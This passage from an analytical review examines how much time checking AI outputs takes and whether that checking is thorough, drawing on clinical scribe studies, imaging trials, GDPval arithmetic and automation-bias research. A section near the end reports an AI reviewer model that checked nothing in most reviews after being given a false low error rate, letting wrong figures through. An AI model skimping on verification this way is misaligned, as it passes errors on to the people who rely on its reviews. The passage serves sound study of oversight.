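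These amounts are small in absolute terms. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that the average time per note fell from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds with Nabla, and from 4 minutes 22 seconds to 4 minutes 4 seconds in the control group. The reduction with Nabla was about 23 seconds larger. Physicians used Nabla in only 29.5 percent of visits, and the average includes the notes they wrote without it. If it made no difference to those other notes, it saved about 78 seconds on each note where they used it. Physicians may have picked the visits where it helped most, so using it everywhere might save less per note.

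Physicians reported that both scribes "occasionally" made clinically significant errors, most commonly omissions and wrong pronouns. Physicians therefore had good reason to keep reading the drafts, but the trial did not measure how long this took.

According to The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds*, a larger study at five US academic health systems compared 1,809 clinicians who adopted a scribe with 6,772 who did not. Adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight-hour day and 13.4 fewer minutes in the health record overall. RheumNow (2026) gives these as decreases of 10 and 3 percent. The researchers suggest that clinicians may have spent some of the saved documentation time on other work in the record, including reviewing notes for accuracy. If so, some of the checking would count toward total time in the record but not toward documentation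 time. The study was observational, and clinicians chose whether to adopt a scribe.

Some studies without a control group report much larger savings. In a paediatric pilot with 84 clinicians, *Effect of a generative artificial intelligence digital scribe* found that they spent 2.8 fewer minutes on notes per appointment after adopting the tool. Part of such a drop can happen without a scribe, as in the UCLA control group, whose time fell by 18 seconds. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 studies, found that results on time savings were more consistently favourable where authors declared financial ties to the product.

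### What clinicians do with a draft note

A simulation in Toronto shows how much the choice of measure matters. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* (Murray, Ha and colleagues, 2026), nine family doctors each saw four actors playing patients, two with an AI scribe and two without. Researchers filmed the visits and coded the videos second by second.

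| Average per visit | Without scribe | With scribe |
|---|---|---|
| Typing | 329 s | 99 s |
| Scrolling | 10 s | 40 s |
| End of conversation to finished note | 155 s | 209 s |
| Whole visit | 923 s | 861 s |

The paper reports a 69 percent reduction in documentation time, which includes typing, handwriting and copying the note into the record, but not reading it. After the patient finished talking, the doctors took 54 seconds longer to complete the note with a scribe than without one, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). The whole visit was not significantly shorter.

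These figures also give a rough estimate of checking time. Of the 209 seconds, typing took 99 and waiting for the draft about 29, which leaves around 80 seconds for reading, scrolling and copying. Without the scribe, about 20 seconds were left after typing. So doctors may have spent roughly a minute longer checking an AI note than looking over their own. The patients were fictional and had almost no medical history, so the doctors had little to look up. They also always saw a patient without the scribe first, which may have affected their speed.

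Clinicians in Sweden spent a median of 93 seconds editing AI-drafted notes, according to software logs. Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated*, measured the time between a clinician's first and last change to a draft inside the scribe program. A doctor who read for two minutes, corrected one word and approved the note would have an editing time close to zero. The researchers also excluded 138,196 notes with no recorded edit, because they couldn't tell whether clinicians had used these as they were, changed them later in the medical record or discarded them. However, the editing time included pauses, and the researchers removed long times only when they exceeded three hours.

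In a survey, 177 clinicians who regularly used the same scribe estimated that a typical note took 4.7 minutes with it and 6.7 minutes before they started using it. Much of the work therefore seems to happen outside the 93 seconds, although people tend to overestimate how long tasks take.

O'Kane and colleagues report a mean of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft in simulations, and note that researchers seldom measure the editing burden. Their mean is three times the Swedish median and six times the 45 seconds of reading that Akhlaghi and colleagues calculated from word counts. The figures may differ partly because they cover different things. O'Kane's is an average for editing a whole draft, the Swedish median is the time between two keystrokes, and Akhlaghi's assumes a single uninterrupted read. For a routine note that the doctor remembers well, a minute or two of checking would fit most of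 this evidence, but none of these studies timed that directly.

### Record summaries and chronic-disease reports

An AI scribe drafts a note on a conversation the doctor has just had, while a record summary covers months or years of notes, many written by other people, so that the doctor doesn't have to read them.

*Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries* (Silberlust, Solanki and colleagues, 2025) compared chart-review time for 17 clinicians at NYU Langone Health in New York in the three months before and after they received AI summaries. Average time per visit fell from 3 minutes 22 seconds to 3 minutes 4 seconds, a difference that was not statistically significant. Eleven clinicians got faster and six got slower. The six clinicians with the longest review times beforehand saved 49 seconds per visit, while the other eleven saved one second. Some of the 49-second drop may be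 regression to the mean, since people selected for unusually high times tend to have lower ones later, and the study had no control group to test this.

The log covers all chart review, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent on the summary. But only five of the 22 clinicians surveyed said they sometimes skipped the full-length notes because of the summary. Clinicians had reason to be cautious, since they marked 86 of the 444 summaries they gave feedback on as too short or missing important information, and 13 as containing inaccurate or invented information. One summary wrongly stated that a patient was not taking blood thinners. A few of the other reported errors were correct details that the clinician had overlooked, so clinicians spent some of their checking time questioning accurate information.

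*Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to make checking easier. It drafts reports for patients with conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure, and places the relevant chart next to each piece of text. Three physicians reviewed 24 reports. They changed an estimated 8.3 percent of the content and found no safety-critical problems, but they did not feel they had saved time. They rated time and effort saved at 4.79 on a ten-point scale where 5 meant the same as writing by hand, and one physician's ratings averaged 4.

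Zhang and colleagues explain this by the physicians' liability for the report, which led them to verify all of it, however good the draft was. That is plausible, but the study relies on ratings from three people and did not measure time. The paper says that writing such a report by hand typically takes at least 15 minutes, but does not say how the researchers arrived at that figure. It is not an estimate of how long checking a report takes.

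### Scans

Studies of medical imaging measure time more accurately, but they test few people. In *AI-Assisted Brain Tumor MRI Reporting and Treatment-Planning Segmentation*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked two neuroradiologists to report on the same 30 brain scans with and without AI. The system marked possible tumours and listed their positions and sizes. With AI, the more experienced neuroradiologist's average time fell from 1.43 to 0.93 minutes per scan. The other's fell from 3.37 to 2.68 minutes, but the times varied so much between scans that the change was not statistically significant.

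These times include looking at the images and writing the report, but not consulting the patient's history and earlier scans, which radiologists normally do. An older study that Hong and colleagues cite found that interpreting a brain MRI ordinarily takes 10 to 18 minutes, so the half minute saved in the experiment could be a much smaller share of the time a reading takes in practice.

In a second task, a neurosurgeon and a radiation oncologist outlined the tumours for treatment planning. When they had AI-drawn outlines to correct, the neurosurgeon's average time fell from 1.82 to 0.16 minutes per case and the oncologist's from 6.15 to 1.47. The study timed the doctors only while they were actively drawing, editing or confirming an outline, not during general browsing of the images. The neurosurgeon's median time with AI was zero because in at least half the cases he or she accepted the outline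 unchanged, and the time spent looking at it did not count. The savings appear to be the largest in any of the studies, but they show how much drawing time the AI saved and almost nothing about how long the doctors took to check its outlines.

The shortest times come from breast ultrasound. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026), six radiologists assessed 258 cases, half of them cancers, first without AI and then with it at least two weeks later. The median time per case fell from 6.0 to 3.0 seconds. Accuracy was 79.1 percent without AI and 83.9 percent with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The workstation timed each case from when it appeared on the screen until the radiologist made a decision, so the times exclude scanning the patient, comparing mammograms and writing a report.

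In the first session, the radiologists drew a box around the lesion. In the second, they could adjust a box the AI had already drawn, so some of the three seconds saved was drawing time. Practice may also have helped, because the AI session always came second, when the radiologists had already seen all the cases. Hong and colleagues put the AI session first, which would tend to hide any time saved. Both papers have authors affiliated with the company that made the software.

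### Comparing the times

The figures in the table are averages per output unless marked otherwise. They include checking, but most include other work too.

| Output | Time with AI | Time without AI | Not measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code suggestion (2022) | About 3 s of verifying | No comparison | Testing, and checking while typing |
| Agent-written pull request | No reading time available | 10–15% of working time for all code review | Minutes of active reading |
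| Job cover letter | 1.2 min from draft to submission | No comparison | Reading apart from editing |
| Patient message | 53 s before starting the reply (median) | 34 s (median) | Checking during editing |
| Clinical note, UCLA trial (Nabla) | 3 min 49 s in notes | 4 min 4 s | Checking apart from writing |
| Clinical note, Toronto simulation | 209 s after the conversation | 155 s | Reading, except by subtraction |
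| Clinical note, Swedish logs | 93 s of editing (median) | 6.7 min for the whole note, from memory | Reading before the first edit |
| Clinical note, other simulations | 4.5 min of editing | No comparison | Checking apart from repair |
| Record summary | 3 min 4 s of chart review | 3 min 22 s | Time on the summary itself |
| Chronic-disease report | Rated about the same as by hand | At least 15 min, as stated | Any clocked time |
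| Brain MRI report, two readers | 0.9 and 2.7 min | 1.4 and 3.4 min | History and earlier scans |
| Tumour outline, two readers | 0.2 and 1.5 min | 1.8 and 6.2 min | Looking without editing |
| Breast ultrasound, six readers | 3 s (median) | 6 s (median) | Scanning, mammograms and report |

Checking tends to be quick when the person has a source at hand to compare with the output. A radiologist sees the AI's box and the lesion inside it on the same screen, and a clinician answering a message has the patient's question beside the draft. The source for a clinical note is a conversation, which the doctor has to check from memory. She can see a drug that the AI wrongly added to the note, but she will notice a missing one only if she remembers the patient mentioning it. O'Kane and colleagues report that omissions are more common than inventions in AI notes and may be harder to spot for this reason.

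Checking takes longer when the checker has to rebuild the reasoning behind an output. The clinician whose discharge summary listed an unexplained combination of painkillers could confirm every drug without knowing whether the combination was sensible. A reviewer of agent-written code may find that every test passes and still have to work out why the agent chose that approach. The ratings of the chronic-disease reports are consistent with this. Physicians rated the drafts highest on describing how well patients had followed their treatment, which the physicians could compare with the charts, and lowest on recommending next steps, which they had to think through.

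Even when the source needed for a check exists, reaching it may take time. Hugie, Irger and colleagues (2026), in *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, watched ten scientists use an AI agent to analyse their own tissue images. To check whether the agent had found cell edges correctly, a scientist needs to overlay them on the image and zoom in. The agent mostly returned fixed plots, and four of the ten used a separate image viewer to inspect the data or results. One needed changes to scripts and settings, and got a working view 24 minutes after the first failed attempt.

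The length of the output could explain part of the pattern. An ultrasound case requires one decision about one lesion, while a report or a large code change contains dozens of claims. None of these studies compared outputs of equal length that differed only in how easily people could look up the answer. Easy access to sources may also help less than expected, since physicians in the chronic-disease study had a chart beside each passage and still felt they saved no time.

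## When checking uses up the time AI saves

Whether an AI draft saves time depends on how long it takes to check and how often the person rejects it. Suppose an expert asks an AI system for a draft, reviews it, and does the whole job herself if she rejects it. On average this takes

expected time = model time + checking time + (chance of rejection × unaided time).

She spends the model time and the checking time whatever she decides. So AI saves her time only if

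chance of acceptance > (model time + checking time) ÷ unaided time.

If a draft arrives instantly and checking it takes half as long as doing the job, the user has to accept more than half of the drafts to save time.

### GDPval's figures

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) provides numbers for this formula. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work, and other experts blindly compared AI systems' results with the human ones. On 220 of these tasks, unaided work took an average of 404 minutes and review took 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes to produce a draft, and the graders preferred 39 percent of its drafts to the expert's version.

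With one try per task, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. That is 1.12 times as fast as working unaided and saves 11 percent of the time. If the expert instead keeps asking for new drafts until she accepts one, and every draft has the same 39 percent chance of being accepted, she reviews 2.6 drafts on average. This takes 291 minutes and makes her 1.39 times as fast as working unaided.

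GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the expert if you count only the time the model took. Lijo points out that OpenAI used this kind of comparison in its announcement of GDPval, where it described frontier models as roughly 100 times faster than experts.

GPT-5 saves time only if more than 28 percent (113.5/404) of its outputs are accepted. The older GPT-4o's acceptance rate was 12.5 percent, well below that threshold. Trying GPT-4o once made the work take about 15 percent longer, and retrying until it produced an acceptable draft more than doubled the time.

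### Better models and the ceiling

Acceptance has risen substantially since these 2025 results. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* reports a GDPval win-or-tie rate of 70.9 percent for that model and 38.8 percent for GPT-5. The rate had reached 84.9 percent by April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). The result tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a later model, don't include GDPval. Artificial Analysis (2026) runs an adapted version of the test but reports Elo ratings, which rank models by relative performance and can't be used as acceptance rates.

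The table shows how many times faster the expert would work with AI than without it, assuming that a GPT-5.5 draft takes as long to produce and review as a GPT-5 draft did.

| Acceptance and review time | One try | Repeated tries | If she accepted every draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39% (GPT-5), 109 min | 1.12 | 1.39 | 3.56 |
| 39% (GPT-5), 54.5 min | 1.32 | 2.67 | 6.85 |
| 84.9% (GPT-5.5), 109 min | 2.32 | 3.02 | 3.56 |
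| 84.9% (GPT-5.5), 54.5 min | 3.37 | 5.81 | 6.85 |

The last column gives the maximum speedup, which only faster review can raise. If an expert spends 109 minutes reviewing each output, even a perfect model that answered instantly would make her only 3.7 times as fast (404/109).

Checking also takes up a larger share of the total time as models improve. When the model gets one try, checking accounts for 30 percent of the expected time at GPT-5's acceptance rate and 62 percent at GPT-5.5's. Each extra percentage point of acceptance saves about four minutes, so raising acceptance from GPT-5.5's rate to 100 percent would save another 61 minutes. Halving the review time would save nearly as much, 54.5 minutes.

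However, acceptance depends heavily on the kind of work. The best model scores 75.5 percent on the multi-hour banking, law and consulting tasks in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) uses much harder professional tasks, chosen for their economic value, and the best model scores 12 percent on them. Benchmark scores aren't acceptance rates, but if experts could use only 12 percent of drafts and review took as large a share of the work as in GDPval, asking for a draft would take more time than it saved.

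### How solid the GDPval numbers are

The 109 minutes is how long graders took, not users. A grader opened an unfamiliar request with its reference files, ranked two or more pieces of work and wrote a detailed justification. A user who had set the task herself would already know the request and have only one draft to read, so she might be faster. But she might also need to check more carefully, because a grader could prefer one spreadsheet to another without tracing every figure and wouldn't have to answer for a mistake. A user's checking time could therefore be well above or below 109 minutes.

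The unaided time is also uncertain. Experts reported it themselves, though other reviewers validated it, and the paper's summary statistics give an average of 9.5 hours rather than 6.7 for the same 220 tasks. The longer time would raise the ceiling to 5.2. Patwardhan and colleagues also leave out any time spent reviewing the expert's own work. If a supervisor would have spent 109 minutes reviewing it anyway, the total time without AI would be 513 minutes and the ceiling would be 4.7.

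The most important assumption is that a rejected draft is worthless. "Rejected" here means only that a grader preferred the human version. When other experts rated a set of GPT-5's losing drafts, they called about 29 percent of them bad or catastrophic. They considered most of the rest acceptable but weaker than the human version, and in 23 percent of ratings they thought the AI draft was better. If the expert redid only the bad and catastrophic drafts, she would accept about 82 percent, and trying GPT-5 once per task would make her 2.2 times as fast, but some of the work she handed over would be worse than her own. Lijo doesn't choose a standard and instead varies the time needed to fix a failed draft from nothing to a full redo, which gives a speedup between 1.12 and 3.56.

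Calculating from averages can overstate the time AI saves. The published speedups match a calculation that multiplies the average rejection rate by the average unaided time, but acceptance was highest on tasks under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. Suppose experts accept 58 percent of drafts on a 100-minute task and 20 percent on a 700-minute one. The average rejection rate is 61 percent and the average time is 400 minutes, which implies 244 minutes of redoing per task. Calculating each task separately gives an average of 301 minutes, enough to turn the time saved by trying GPT-5 once into a small loss.

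A model that fails because a task is beyond it will probably fail again on repeated tries. But in a footnote, Patwardhan and colleagues suggest that their formula underestimates how much the model helps, because the professional will improve her instructions after each failure and review faster as she gets more comfortable with the task. Their numbers include neither effect, and finding out whether review gets faster requires timing people.

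Finally, the formula assumes the reviewer's verdict is correct. Yet two human graders agreed on only 71 percent of comparisons, so which drafts pass depends partly on the reviewer. Some faulty drafts will pass, and the formula doesn't count the cost of their errors. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out catastrophic mistakes, which can be disproportionately expensive in some fields.

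### The break-even error cost

To account for those mistakes without deciding in advance how bad they are, Lijo calculates the price at which they cancel out the time saved:

break-even error cost = minutes saved per task ÷ extra escaped errors per task.

"Extra" means compared with unaided work, because people make mistakes without AI too. Suppose AI saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three more errors per hundred tasks. The break-even point is 18/0.03, or 600 minutes per extra error. The tool is worth using if dealing with an escaped error takes less than ten hours of work on average. Fixing a wrong colour on a slide almost certainly takes less, but sorting out a wrong figure in a loan agreement could easily take more.

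Lijo applies this to an experiment in which consultants used GPT-4 on a business problem that researchers had chosen because the model handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and got the right answer 84.5 percent of the time. Those with GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60 percent of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes per task but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per hundred, so the break-even point is about 47 minutes to undo each extra wrong answer. Undoing a wrong recommendation to a client would usually take longer than that, so AI probably added to the total time, even though the consultants finished the task itself 30 percent faster.

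The calculation needs an independent audit of finished work, with and without AI, and few studies have one.

### Does automating get cheaper faster than verifying?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply this reasoning to the whole economy. They argue that as AI systems take over more work, growth will depend less on how much the systems can produce than on how much of it people can verify. Their theoretical model compares two costs for each task:

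cost to automate = complexity of the task ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback delay ÷ expert's experience

The cost to automate keeps falling as computing power and knowledge grow, though GDPval's prices don't quite follow that pattern because better models can use more computing power on each task. A GPT-4o draft cost about 7 cents and a GPT-5 draft about 76 cents. The review cost $86, so it would remain the larger expense even if drafts stopped getting cheaper.

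The claim about verification is weaker because Catalini and colleagues' cost to verify covers much more than checking time. They multiply the wage by the whole feedback delay, which is the time until it becomes clear whether an output was right, because someone is responsible for the outcome until then. That delay may be milliseconds for a programming error and years for a venture investment. An investor who waits five years to learn whether an AI system's advice was good isn't checking it for five years.

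Experience shortens the delay in the model because an expert can anticipate how things will turn out, but it also raises the expert's wage. An expert who checks twice as fast but charges three times as much costs 50 percent more per check. Catalini and colleagues expect such experts to become scarcer as AI takes over the junior work through which people learn to judge quality. In the MIT Sloan article *Seeing real value from AI*, Murray cites an early sign from the paper, a fall of around 16 percent in employment among younger workers in AI-exposed roles. This doesn't yet show a shortage of people who can check, since juniors take years to become experts.

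Catalini and colleagues also argue that a firm may use AI output unverified when a task is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, because the firm keeps the savings while others bear part of the harm. This is plausible when a missed error harms customers or the public. It is less plausible when the firm itself has to pay for the error, which is why they recommend liability rules.

The most obvious objection is that some checks can be automated. A test suite can check a program in seconds, and a proof checker can confirm a mathematical proof without anyone reading it. Catalini and colleagues reply that a check that can be codified counts as execution, not verification. Their conclusion then holds partly by definition, because "verification" means whatever people still have to judge for themselves. How much of that work remains matters in practice, but it can't be determined from their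 model. Computing power appears only in the cost to automate, so the equations don't account for tools that help people check faster, even though Catalini and colleagues recommend investing in them.

AI systems can also check each other's work. Catalini and colleagues call this a "tempting shortcut", because systems with the same blind spots will miss the same errors. In an experiment by Lijo, an AI reviewer compared AI-drafted financial briefs with company filings, and it caught all 25 seeded errors when it looked up all nine figures in each brief. So AI review can work well when the right answer is written down. But the experiment couldn't test for shared blind spots, because the drafting model didn't make the seeded errors and made none of its own in 140 briefs.

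Once a system has a good record, an organisation can save time by checking only a sample of its outputs. If 299 randomly chosen outputs are all sound, the organisation can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 1 percent. At 109 minutes each, those checks would take 543 hours, and they would cover only that kind of task and that version of the system. If the organisation then reviews one output in ten, and 1 percent of all outputs are faulty, it saves an average of 98 minutes per output compared with a full review that catches everything, but misses 0.9 more errors per hundred outputs. Sampling is therefore worthwhile if a missed error does less harm than losing about 180 hours of work, which would make it suitable for most office documents but not for drug doses.

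Verification can still limit the gains from AI, as GDPval's ceiling illustrates, but these objections make it doubtful that verification must fall ever further behind. To show that it must, researchers would need to time reviews of the same kind of work over several years. OpenAI has tracked acceptance over several years, but so far not review time.

### The novelty bottleneck

GDPval's ceiling applies to tasks of a given size. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, asks what happens to human effort as tasks get bigger. In Liang's model, a task consists of E decisions. A share ν of them are novel, meaning that the AI agent can't predict what the person wants and she has to specify it. She also spends an average effort v per decision on verifying, c on correcting and d on dividing up the work. Her total effort is

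human effort = (ν + v + c + d) × E.

A task twice as large therefore takes twice the effort. A better agent makes the sum in brackets smaller, but effort still grows in proportion to E. In simulations where 30 percent of decisions were novel, a more capable agent reduced the effort per decision from 0.84 to 0.36 times the effort needed to specify one decision.

Liang compares this to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a tenth of a program has to run one step at a time, no number of extra processors can make it more than ten times as fast. Similarly, checking in GDPval takes 27 percent of the time the task takes without AI, which limits the speedup to 3.7 times.

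As Liang says, the proportional growth is built into the assumptions. The bolder claim is that human effort either grows in proportion to the task or, if all four terms are zero, doesn't grow at all. Liang considers this the prediction most likely to be wrong, and it could fail in several ways. One high-level instruction may settle many smaller decisions. Automated tests can stop verification from growing with the size of the output, although the person still has to specify what she wants. An agent that learned during the task could need less and less instruction. If the novel share fell in inverse proportion to the number of decisions already made, specification effort would grow only with the logarithm of E, and a million decisions would need about twice as much effort as a thousand. In March 2026, Liang judged that no system could yet do this.

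Sampling is also an exception to the proportional rule for verification, because the 299 checks needed to show that an error rate is below 1 percent are enough for a thousand decisions or a million. But a million decisions with an error rate just under 1 percent contain nearly 10,000 errors, and finding them all would still mean checking every decision.

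## Why faster checking can mean worse checking

GDPval's ceiling rises only if review gets faster, but checking time alone doesn't show whether oversight has improved. If doctors check an AI summary in half the time they needed last year, oversight is twice as efficient only if they still catch as large a share of the faulty summaries. Checking time would also fall if doctors approved summaries without reading them.

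Lijo imagines two analysts who receive the same AI-drafted brief, which would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One compares it with the companies' filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and sends it off after six minutes. If only time is counted, the careful analyst saved 56 minutes and the careless one saved 84, but someone will later have to deal with the two wrong figures the careless analyst left in.

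### Checking as a search

Lijo's model treats checking as a search for a fault that may or may not be there. It borrows its main formula from a theory of searching that the US Navy's operations researchers worked out in the 1940s. If a fault is present, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

chance of finding it = 1 − e^(−V/k),

where k is the mean time it takes to find a fault that is present. With k = 5 minutes, five minutes of checking catch 63 percent of faults, ten catch 86 percent and fifteen catch 95 percent. Every extra five minutes removes the same proportion of the faults that remain.

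The model has three more quantities: the error rate q, the R minutes it takes to repair an error, and the c minutes an escaped error takes later, whoever spends them. The worker knows all three and chooses V to minimize the expected total time, including the time spent later on escaped errors.

After V minutes, the chance that the draft contains a fault she hasn't found is q × e^(−V/k). In the next minute she would find such a fault with a probability of about 1/k, and finding it would save c − R minutes. She should carry on as long as the expected saving is more than the minute it costs her, which means stopping when

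q × e^(−V/k) = k ÷ (c − R).

The left side is the share of outputs that go out with an error if she stops now. The right side doesn't contain q, so she should stop at the same level of escaped errors however reliable the AI is. In Lijo's example, k is 5 minutes, R is 10 and c is 600, which puts this level at 5/590, or 0.85 percent. If we call it t, the best checking time is

V = k × ln(q/t).

With an error rate of 10 percent, that is 12.3 minutes. Because of the logarithm, each tenfold fall in the error rate shortens checking by the same amount, 11.5 minutes in this example, until the rate reaches t. Below t, checking is not worthwhile and the worker should stop. Showing that the error rate is that low would take 352 checks without finding an error, by the same calculation that gave 299 for an error rate of 1 percent.

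In this model, a better AI makes the work faster but doesn't reduce the number of uncaught errors, unless it becomes good enough to use unchecked. Making errors easier to find reduces both the number that go uncaught and the total cost.

### Three reasons for a shorter checking time

The table applies these formulas to a worker whose checking time falls for different reasons.

| What changes | True error rate | Checking time | Detection rate | Outputs with an escaped error |
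|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (k = 5 minutes) | 10% | 12.3 min | 92% | 0.85% |
| The AI improves | 2% | 4.3 min | 58% | 0.85% |
| Faults become easier to find (k = 2.5 minutes) | 10% | 7.9 min | 96% | 0.42% |
| She wrongly believes the error rate is 2% | 10% | 4.3 min | 58% | 4.2% |

Checking time alone doesn't show which worker has a better AI and which one over-trusts the old AI. Both check for 4.3 minutes and catch 58 percent of the faulty outputs, but the over-trusting worker lets through five times as many errors. A lower detection rate is therefore clear evidence of worse oversight only if the AI's error rate has stayed the same.

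If a worker underestimates the AI's error rate by a factor of m but still checks its output, she spends k × ln(m) fewer minutes checking and lets m times as many errors through. Counting the extra work those errors cause later, she loses k × (m − 1 − ln(m)) minutes per output. In the table, where m is 5, she saves 8.4 minutes of checking and repair but causes 20.3 minutes of extra work later, a net loss of about 12 minutes. Overestimating the error rate by the same factor would lose her only 4 minutes, so when in doubt it is better to overestimate it.

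### Which results depend on the assumptions

The model assumes that a draft contains at most one fault that matters, that repairs always work and that the worker never mistakes a sound passage for a faulty one. It also assumes that she decides in advance how long to check and keeps reading to the end even if she finds a fault. In real checking, all of these assumptions are often false.

The logarithm comes from the exponential detection formula. When Lijo tried curves on which the chance of finding a fault rises or falls during the search, the best checking time no longer followed the logarithm of the error rate, and the share of escaped errors changed as the AI improved. If the worker stops at the first fault she finds, escapes would rise slightly as the AI improves, from 0.60 percent of outputs at an error rate of 30 percent to 0.84 percent at an error rate of 2 percent.

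The result on over-trust is more robust. If a worker weighs costs as in the model, believing the AI is more reliable will never make her check longer or catch more errors, whatever the shape of the detection curve. How much her checking time falls does depend on the curve. People may not weigh costs this way at all, and only experiments can show whether they do.

### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested the model on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, the AI reviewer that caught every planted error when it looked up all nine figures in a financial brief. Each lookup showed it one line of a company's accounts. It was told to count each lookup as a loss of 3 minutes and each missed error as a loss of 10 hours, so a full 27-minute check was worthwhile whenever the error rate exceeded 4.5 percent.

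When the reviewer knew the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but in 96 percent of reviews it looked up either none or all of the nine figures. At an error rate of 2 percent, it checked nothing in about three quarters of reviews, and at 10 percent or higher it always checked everything. It rarely checked only some of the figures, even though a single lookup caught about a third of the seeded errors.

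Lijo created over-trust by giving the reviewer 40 draft briefs with an error rate of 30 percent and telling it the rate was 3 percent. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews, and 22.5 percent of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. When it knew the true rate, it let no wrong figures through on the same drafts. Based on the times in its instructions, over-trust saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but caused 135 minutes of later work. The reviewer corrected every error that its lookups exposed, so the extra errors got through only because it looked up less.

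In another version, the instructions also told the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified, but this made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer noted that the 3 percent figure was unverified and then checked nothing, and 17.5 percent of the briefs still went out with an error.

This is good evidence that a false belief about reliability can by itself make checking faster and worse, because only the stated error rate changed. But it is weak evidence about people. The experiment used one AI model, which was told how much time was at stake and largely followed the arithmetic. A nurse judges an alarm system's reliability from months of alarms, and nobody tells her how many minutes would be lost if she missed one. The AI reviewer could also check every figure with nine lookups, whereas a doctor checking a discharge summary can't be sure she has looked everywhere.

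### Automation bias in reading brain scans

Automation bias is people's tendency to rely too heavily on automated systems. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) studied it in nine radiologists who checked 20 scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in the brain's arteries. Each radiologist read every scan once with AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. On half the scans, the AI had wrongly marked at least one spot as an aneurysm.

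With AI, the radiologists' mean reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds. Sensitivity, the share of aneurysms they found, rose from 88 to 97 percent. Specificity, the share of patients without an aneurysm whom they cleared, stayed at 79 percent.

The results were less reassuring for the three least experienced readers, who had worked in neuroradiology for a year or less. With AI, they found every aneurysm, up from 69 percent, but their specificity appeared to fall from 81 to 66 percent. That drop could be chance (p = 0.20). Their ratings of the spots that the AI had wrongly marked are clearer evidence. Without AI, they were certain there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 ratings, but with AI they were certain in only 7. They also recommended a follow-up MRI scan for these spots 21 times with AI and 9 times without it.

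The three most experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 ratings both with and without AI, but AI still saved them about 36 seconds per scan, or 23 percent of their time. The least experienced saved 28 percent. Only the inexperienced readers became more likely to believe the AI's false findings, and measuring time alone would not reveal this difference.

However, someone who recommends an unnecessary scan may not have believed the AI's false finding. Two radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a finding they doubted, because of the possible legal consequences. The study also can't show how AI affects the search for aneurysms that the AI misses, because Kim and colleagues chose scans based on its correct and false findings, not its misses. Many of the readers assumed that the software's makers had tuned it to miss very little, and they worried little about missed aneurysms.

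### Trust and checking in everyday use

Clinicians who trust AI more also report checking it less. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) surveyed staff at a Romanian hospital, 56 of whom used generative AI for clinical documents at least weekly, mostly ChatGPT for letters and discharge summaries. These 56 said they verified an average of 70 percent of outputs line by line. Those who trusted the accuracy of such tools more tended to verify a smaller share, with a rank correlation of −0.31 (−1 is a perfect inverse relation and 0 is none).

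The link is modest, and its direction is unclear. Trust may reduce checking, or people who check less may see fewer errors and so trust the AI more. Similarly, users in the survey who had come across a clinically relevant error estimated that they verified 74 percent of outputs, against 64 percent for the rest, but people who check more will also find more errors. Stoiacovici and colleagues also point out that users might sensibly concentrate on the outputs they consider risky and skim the others.

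In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) asked 917 people in the US and UK questions about news events and the Olympics over three rounds. Everyone could watch the videos that contained the answers, and most could also ask an AI assistant. For one group, the assistant answered correctly in the first two rounds, then gave plausible but false answers in the third.

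Among people who had not watched the relevant part of the video, the false answers cut accuracy to around 20 percent, which is 29 to 32 percentage points below people without AI who hadn't watched it either. Participants who had watched it lost only 5 to 9 points. As with the AI reviewer, most of the harm occurred when people had not looked at the source. Confidence stayed at about 4.5 out of 5 in every group, so asking participants how sure they were would not have exposed the problem.

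With long videos, the misled group finished the third round 24 percent faster than people without AI but was much less accurate. With short videos, it was about as fast as people without AI, probably because some members became suspicious and checked. Participants chose whether to watch, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with. No group received false answers from the start, so the experiment can't show how much of the reliance came from the two good rounds.

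### Tools that make checking faster

If checking is slow because the source is hard to search, a better display should help. In the search model, the display should reduce k, the time it takes to find a fault, without making the user believe faults are rarer than they are. A few experiments have measured both time and accuracy.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge facts that an AI system had extracted from articles about wildlife conservation. Thirty percent of the facts were deliberately wrong. One group had the full article, another saw only the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third saw only an AI-written explanation of the answer.

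| What participants saw | Time per correct judgement | Overall accuracy | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 s | 85.7% | 71.5% |
| Retrieved passages | 33.0 s | 83.1% | 64.7% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 s | 80.8% | 86.5% |

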